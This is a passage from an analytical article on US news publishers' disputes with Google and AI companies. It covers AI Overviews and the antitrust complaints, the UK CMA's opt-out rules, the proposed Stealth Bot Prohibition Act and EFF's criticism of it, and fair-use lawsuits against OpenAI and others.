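Google is now testing its own payments to publishers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) described one pilot in September, in which Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content contributed "significantly" to an AI answer. The publisher sees a monthly sum with no explanation of the calculation, whereas ProRata's publishers know that their share is half. In another pilot, for AI summaries of articles in Google News and the Gemini chatbot, Google asked publishers to grant it broad rights over their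 content or lose their fees, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026).

### AI Overviews and the antitrust letter

On 14 May 2024 Google released AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries at the top of search results, across the United States. CJR reported that Coffey told CNN the change would be "catastrophic" for her members.

Two weeks later Coffey (2024) wrote to the heads of the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asking them to stop the expansion of AI Overviews and to investigate Google under the laws against monopolisation and unfair competition. Her central claim was that a publisher could leave AI Overviews only by effectively leaving search. She had made the same argument in the Senate, before the product was in wide use. She also had a precedent in an FTC investigation that began over a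 decade earlier, after which Google had promised to stop taking rivals' content and to stop threatening to delist those that protested.

Coffey's forecasts were weaker. She cited estimates that Google's AI products would cut some sites' traffic by 64% and that 90% of searches would never lead away from Google's results page. In the News/Media Alliance's accompanying release, she applied the 90% figure to users instead of searches, a different and much more dramatic claim.

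Google said that a site in an AI Overview "actually gets more traffic" than it would from an ordinary link. Reason, a libertarian magazine that criticised the letter, repeated this claim and noted that publishers had told the New York Times it was too early to see any difference. This was a reasonable objection in May 2024, but later evidence mostly supports Coffey's view that traffic would fall. A randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop users found that AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary 1% of the time, CJR reported. These losses are large, though well short of the figures in her letter.

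The letter also objected to Google's removal of some publishers' coupon, betting and lottery pages from its results under a new spam policy. Coffey complained that AI Overviews were displaying promotional codes while publishers' coupon pages, which help pay for journalism, disappeared. The dispute was still going on 7 October 2026, when the News/Media Alliance (2026) asked the same two agencies to investigate Google's spam policies.

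### AI Mode and the search monopoly case

The Alliance also took its dispute with Google into the Justice Department's existing case against the company. Judge Amit Mehta had found in 2024 that Google unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, and by the spring of 2025 he was considering remedies. The government had proposed letting publishers refuse two uses of their content, search indexing and AI training. On 9 May, in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025), the Alliance asked Mehta to make clear that publishers could also refuse retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind AI Overviews, without any penalty in ordinary search.

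The lawyers wrote in their brief that "Google takes what others must negotiate for." Publishers can block the crawlers of companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity, which gives those companies a reason to pay, but publishers can't block Google without losing too much search traffic. The brief cited Google's own estimate, from a 2019 dispute over European copyright law, that the kind of restriction publishers would need would cut their search traffic by 45%. It also named ProRata among the companies competing with Google for articles. ProRata was promising half its revenue for content that Google could use without paying, so Google's position threatened the Alliance's new licensing programme as well as its members' traffic.

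An internal Google document from the trial supported the Alliance's position. It showed staff choosing "no new controls" for publishers and describing the use of web content in AI answers as "evolving into a space for monetization". 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Mode is ‘the definition of theft,’ publishers say* also reported that Google had considered opt-out controls but not introduced them.

Later in May 2025, Google launched AI Mode, which lets people use its search engine like a chatbot. In a News/Media Alliance statement, Coffey said that links had been the "last redeeming quality of search" and that Google now took content by force, "the definition of theft". Neither "theft" nor her claim that Google gave "no return" is quite right, because publishers do let Google crawl their sites and AI Mode does contain links. The Alliance's lawyers had made a much stronger argument, that a monopolist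 gave publishers no realistic way to refuse. Coffey came closer to it that July in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), where she said there was "no meaningful way to opt out" without vanishing from search, though she also called Google's conduct "parasitic".

Mehta's September 2025 ruling required Google to share search data with competitors but did not let publishers refuse AI uses separately, as they had wanted to. Coffey called it "a missed opportunity" in a statement from the News/Media Alliance. She told Digiday that the Alliance was exploring its next steps but would not say what they were.

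### What publishers can now refuse

On 28 January 2026 the UK competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), proposed new rules for Google in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google promptly announced in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of AI features in search. Coffey was "cautiously optimistic", according to the News/Media Alliance, but wanted a full opt-out in the United States with no penalty in traditional search.

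She also welcomed Google's announcement as a "tacit acknowledgement" that the law requires permission to use copyrighted work. It doesn't show that, because a company can offer an opt-out to satisfy a regulator while still believing it needs no permission. Her enthusiasm was a little surprising, since she had criticised opt-outs in the Senate. Most likely, she thought a flawed way to refuse Google was better than none.

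The Telegraph reported that Google called news publishers "free riders" in its submission to the CMA. In a reply published by the News/Media Alliance, Coffey argued that if Google really provided all the value, it could let publishers opt out and see what the market did.

On 3 June the CMA made its rules binding. They require Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of the fine-tuning of AI models, and to credit publishers with clear links. The same day, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. Google said that opting out would not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. It started with some British sites and promised to extend the setting worldwide. *Search generative AI controls rolling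 out beyond the UK*, from the marketing agency Herdl, reports that some American site owners have since seen it.

The setting does not stop Google from training models on a site's articles; publishers must use a separate control for that. The setting also applies only to whole sites or large sections, so a newspaper can't withhold one investigation while leaving its weather page available. The CMA has given Google until 3 March 2027 to provide controls for individual pages, according to PPC Land. British publishers have had a legal right to the main protections since 3 December 2026, while American publishers have to rely on Google's promise.

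Google has started placing Top Stories, its row of prominent news links, inside AI Overviews. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, warned that a site that opts out of Google's AI search features could lose its place there. Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media Group, objected in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that publishers could not opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode separately.

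A publisher that opts out alone also gives Google little reason to pay, because Google can still answer the question from other sites. Google warns in its instructions that material from those sites may resemble the excluded publisher's, PPC Land reported. For example, if one paper in a city withholds its account of a council vote, Google can use a rival's. The two papers would have more leverage if they refused together, but without an exemption like the one in the JCPA, agreeing to do so could break antitrust law.

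## Court cases and a bill against disguised crawlers, 2025 and 2026

An AI company has little reason to pay for articles it can copy anyway, so a publisher that wants to sell licences must first be able to refuse access. Coffey told the Senate in early 2024 that publishers could not reliably do this. Their main tool is robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. In written answers to Senator Josh Hawley, Coffey acknowledged that OpenAI and some other developers had agreed to honour the file, and that at least 250 top websites had blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, within three weeks in September 2023. But she pointed out that nothing required developers to obey the file, or scrapers to identify themselves accurately.

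A crawler can ignore robots.txt much more easily if it gives a false name. When software requests a page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. A newspaper can use robots.txt to tell GPTBot to stay out, and if GPTBot comes anyway, the newspaper's server can recognise the name and refuse the request. The same server will probably admit a crawler that identifies itself as a Firefox browser. The bill that Coffey promoted in 2026 deals with crawlers that hide their identity, and it would not make a crawler that gives its real name obey robots.txt.

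### What the bill prohibits

Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) in the House on 23 July 2026. The Alliance wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a bot broadly, as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website, including AI agents that visit sites on a person's behalf. A stealth bot is one that does so "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". A bot can qualify by sending an inaccurate user-agent string, or by giving its real name but failing to disclose how it will use the pages, such as for search indexing, training or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

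Running a stealth bot would not in itself be illegal. The bill prohibits two kinds of conduct:

- using a stealth bot in a way that will probably harm or strain a website's "technical or commercial operation"
- intentionally making a bot look like a human visitor, if its use is "in connection with" generative AI

The lawyer Evan Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, noted that the rule on disguise has no similar test of harm, and that people on both sides discuss stealth bots in broader terms than the prohibitions use. The Alliance says the bill would require AI stealth crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, but the House text contains no such general duty. An undisclosed crawler that visited a few pages a day, burdened nobody and had no connection with generative AI would remain legal.

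The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue for an injunction or for a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation. State attorneys general could seek injunctions and damages for their residents, but not while a federal case against the same defendant over the same violation was pending. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

The bill does not explain how to count violations. For a disguised crawler that copied 1,000 articles, the maximum penalty would be $53,000 if a judge treated the whole crawl as one violation, or $53 million if the judge counted each article. The bill gives the FTC no power to issue regulations, so the courts would have to decide.

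Publishers could not sue under the bill. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* says the bill "gives publishers the tools to block bad bots", which is true only in that a server can more easily block a crawler that gives its real name. A crawler that announced it was collecting articles for training and then ignored robots.txt would break neither prohibition, so the publisher would have to block it or sue under some other law.

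The bill could still help licensing by making unlicensed articles harder to get. Coffey told AdExchanger that disguised bots were "creating a reseller market", in which companies scrape articles and sell them on. Those companies compete with publishers for the same customers but have no newsroom to pay for. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) lists Bria, the Alliance's licensing partner, among the bill's supporters. Bria would benefit commercially if scraped content became scarcer.

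Coffey also said that many of the bots come from Russia and China. This may help the bill win votes, but the FTC would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in either country. The prohibition on harmful access does cover anyone who directs or causes a stealth bot's deployment, so an American company could not safely hire a foreign scraper. It is less clear whether the bill would reach an American company that bought data the scraper had already collected.

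### The campaign in Congress and New York

In late September the Alliance brought more than 300 publishing executives to Washington to lobby for the bill (Guaglione, 2026, *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*). They included Roger Lynch of Condé Nast, who had testified with Coffey in 2024, and Debi Chirichella of Hearst Magazines, who had led the search that chose Coffey and now chaired the Alliance's board. The publisher of the Santa Fe New Mexican and the chief executive of the Seattle Times also went. The Alliance organises a lobbying trip every year, but this one focused on a single bill.

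It also gave newspapers an article called "Stop the Bad Bots to Save the News", which they could print under Coffey's name or use as the basis for their own editorial. The second option is questionable because readers might mistake a lobbying group's text for their local paper's independent opinion.

Publishers pay for the server capacity that bots use whether or not the copying is lawful, so their complaint about this expense does not depend on how courts interpret fair use. The Alliance estimated that deceptive bots make up more than half the traffic on some publishers' sites, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico, told AdExchanger that a quarter of Politico's hosting costs now go on managing bots. Both figures come from supporters of the bill, and the Alliance's estimate may apply to very few sites.

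Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version of the bill in November, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*. The News/Media Alliance announced a letter of support from 131 organisations in *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026), dated 18 November.

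Neither version is close to becoming law. The House bill was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*), and the Senate bill is less than three weeks old. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act ran out of time at the same point four years earlier, even though a committee had approved it.

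A similar bill has advanced further in New York, where the legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in early June, PYMNTS reported. Unlike the federal bill, it protects only news sites. It still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on 3 August, according to TollBit (2026), a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access. Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have considered similar rules.

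Stan reported that the Alliance presents the federal bill as a way to set one national standard. The House text would not do that, because it leaves rights and remedies under state law untouched. If Hochul signed the New York act and Congress passed the federal one, a company that crawled New York newspapers would have to comply with both.

### Journalists and researchers who hide their crawlers

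The most detailed criticism comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, published on 23 November, Daly and Noble (2026) agreed that aggressive crawlers slow websites down or take them offline, and that AI has made this more common, but they objected to unmasking bots as the solution.

In July, EFF had explained why in a post about the New York act. A crawler strains a server by requesting too many pages too quickly, whether or not it gives its name. EFF therefore thought websites should use technical measures against excessive crawling and leave anonymous visitors alone. It also worried that publishers would use disclosure to shut out anyone who had not bought a licence, and that news sites could get court orders under the act to identify a crawler's operator without evidence that the operator had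 broken the law.

Journalists are among the people who need anonymity. EFF gave the example of The Markup, a non-profit news site that investigated whether Amazon put its own brands ahead of better-rated competitors. The Markup had its crawlers identify themselves as Firefox browsers so that it would get the same results as ordinary shoppers. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, used a tool that imitated an Amazon customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

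Researchers have the same problem. If a university is studying whether a shop charges people in rich neighbourhoods more, and its software announces the study with every request, the shop can show it the lower price every time. Companies can also block their critics, and EFF noted that Facebook had shut down the accounts of researchers studying misinformation there.

Coffey does not appear to have answered these objections directly. She came closest when she told AdExchanger that the bill is "so reasonable and on its face unobjectionable". Binder told the same publication that a bot hiding its identity was probably up to no good, but The Markup's crawlers are a clear counterexample.

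The House text probably threatens The Markup less than EFF's argument might suggest. The Markup's crawlers would count as stealth bots, but a few thousand page requests would hardly burden Amazon's servers. The word "commercial" is more worrying, because an unflattering story could reduce Amazon's sales. Still, the text probably requires the harm to come from how the bot accesses the site, not from what a journalist later publishes. A small newsroom might hesitate to defend that reading against Amazon's lawyers.

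The rule against disguise is a bigger danger. A reporter who collects 20,000 product pages today might well ask a language model to sort them. If her crawler had posed as a human shopper, Amazon could argue that she had disguised it "in connection with" generative AI, and nobody would have to show any harm. The bill has no exemption for journalism, academic research or security testing. Coffey is right that the bill would leave a lot of anonymous crawling alone, but it is odd for an association of news publishers to put reporters at this risk. An exemption would help, though Congress would have to write it carefully so that an AI company could not collect training data through a friendly research lab.

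Coffey has a better answer to EFF's preference for technical measures: she told MediaPost that "existing technical tools simply aren’t enough" against bots that disguise themselves. Brown noted that some scrapers look like readers at home because they send their requests through residential internet addresses. If a newspaper allows each address 100 pages an hour, a scraper with 10,000 addresses can stay under the limit by taking 20 pages through each, and still collect 200,000 pages an hour. So EFF goes too far when it treats anonymity as irrelevant to the strain on servers.

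### Fair use after the first rulings

Publishers have gone to court over articles that AI companies have already copied, which the bill would not address. In 2025, fourteen news and magazine publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI start-up. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a judge rejected Cohere's motion to dismiss. The ruling allowed the suit to continue but did not establish that Cohere had infringed copyright.

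The publishers brought the Cohere case in their own names. In such suits, the Alliance usually supports its members publicly and sometimes files an amicus brief, an outsider's argument to the court. When another group of newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, Coffey praised them in the News/Media Alliance's *Statement* on the suit and promised to "continue to support our members who are fighting".

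In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in favour of AI companies. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. Both rejected the authors' claim that they had lost licence fees for training. Chhabria considered the argument circular, an objection that applies equally to Coffey's testimony.

But Chhabria also wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, and ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of this. The rulings therefore gave more support to Coffey's claim that chatbots compete with newspapers than to her claim about lost fees. Alsup's ruling did not protect Anthropic from claims over pirated books, which the company settled for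 $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

Copyright owners then won an appeal on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by using summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The News/Media Alliance (2025) had filed a brief supporting Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle whether a company may train a chatbot on newspapers. It may be more useful to publishers in disputes about RAG, because a service that answers questions about current news competes with its sources much as ROSS competed with Westlaw.

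No appeals court has yet decided whether training generative AI on news articles is fair use. The California rulings do not bind other judges, and the Third Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in New York, where the largest news cases are. Governments may also change the law. Sixty-three media organisations signed a letter in October 2026 opposing a proposed change to Australian copyright law.

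### The brief against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times's suit is now part of a combined case before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the two sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Alliance filed its amicus brief on 30 October. The National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and ProPublica also signed it, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI*. ProPublica, which sided with the Alliance in this case, is also one of EFF's examples of a newsroom that needs disguised tools.

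The brief supports publishers whose claims cover both training and RAG. In August, the Alliance had argued against unlicensed training in general in the Mosaic litigation, a suit over books. The Alliance says it argued in that brief that Congress had chosen exclusive rights and voluntary licensing to encourage new work, and that the defendants had copied books for their expressive content. Coffey had made both points to senators in 2023 and 2024.

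Her argument about lost fees may do better in New York than it did in California. The Times wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of the recent lower-court rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Alliance's white paper relied on the Second Circuit's decision in the Texaco photocopying case, which Stein has to follow unless he finds that training is a different kind of use.

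Law professor Matthew Sag argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that copyright owners cannot control a market for transformative uses, which give copied material a substantially new purpose. He added that a company may buy a licence to get access to content or avoid a lawsuit, so such deals do not prove that a broader market for training rights exists.

This is a serious objection to using the Alliance's own licences as evidence. ProRata and Bria pay for articles that their systems retrieve, so their payments are weak evidence of the price of training. The licences are stronger evidence against OpenAI's RAG products, because they cover roughly the same use. Sag also argued that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The Alliance's template contracts are a partial answer, but developers train on text from millions of sites.

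The federal government has sided with OpenAI. In a brief filed in early September, the Justice Department asked the court to consider training separately from a model's public answers, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On this view, training a model on an article would not infringe copyright unless some separate use replaced the original expression. A publisher could lose its claim over training and still win one over an answer that reproduced most of an article.

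OpenAI has also argued that publishers could have used robots.txt to refuse access. PPC Land reported that OpenAI announced its ChatGPT-User agent, which fetches pages for people using the chatbot, in March 2023 and said the agent would obey the file. The argument is fair against a publisher that knew about the agent and let it in, but it is a poor defence for training on articles OpenAI had collected before it told publishers how to object. Coffey had already called such opt-outs "too little, too late" in her 2024 answers.

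OpenAI's figures weaken the argument further. The company said that more than 96% of the copies publishers attribute to its browsing tool involved only snippets from Microsoft's Bing, with no request to the publisher's website. Those snippets came from an index that Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, had built, so a newspaper that blocked only OpenAI's agents would not have stopped bingbot from collecting its articles. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act might not have helped either, because its rules on disguise do not stop a properly disclosed search crawler from supplying text to an AI company.

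Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. *Majority of 'In Re* (Harfield, 2026), an article for the Copyright Alliance, reports that most of the first 52 supported the copyright owners. The Alliance had filed one of those 52. EFF and Public Knowledge backed OpenAI and Microsoft. The number on each side matters little, since Stein must decide on the law and the evidence, and the losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit.
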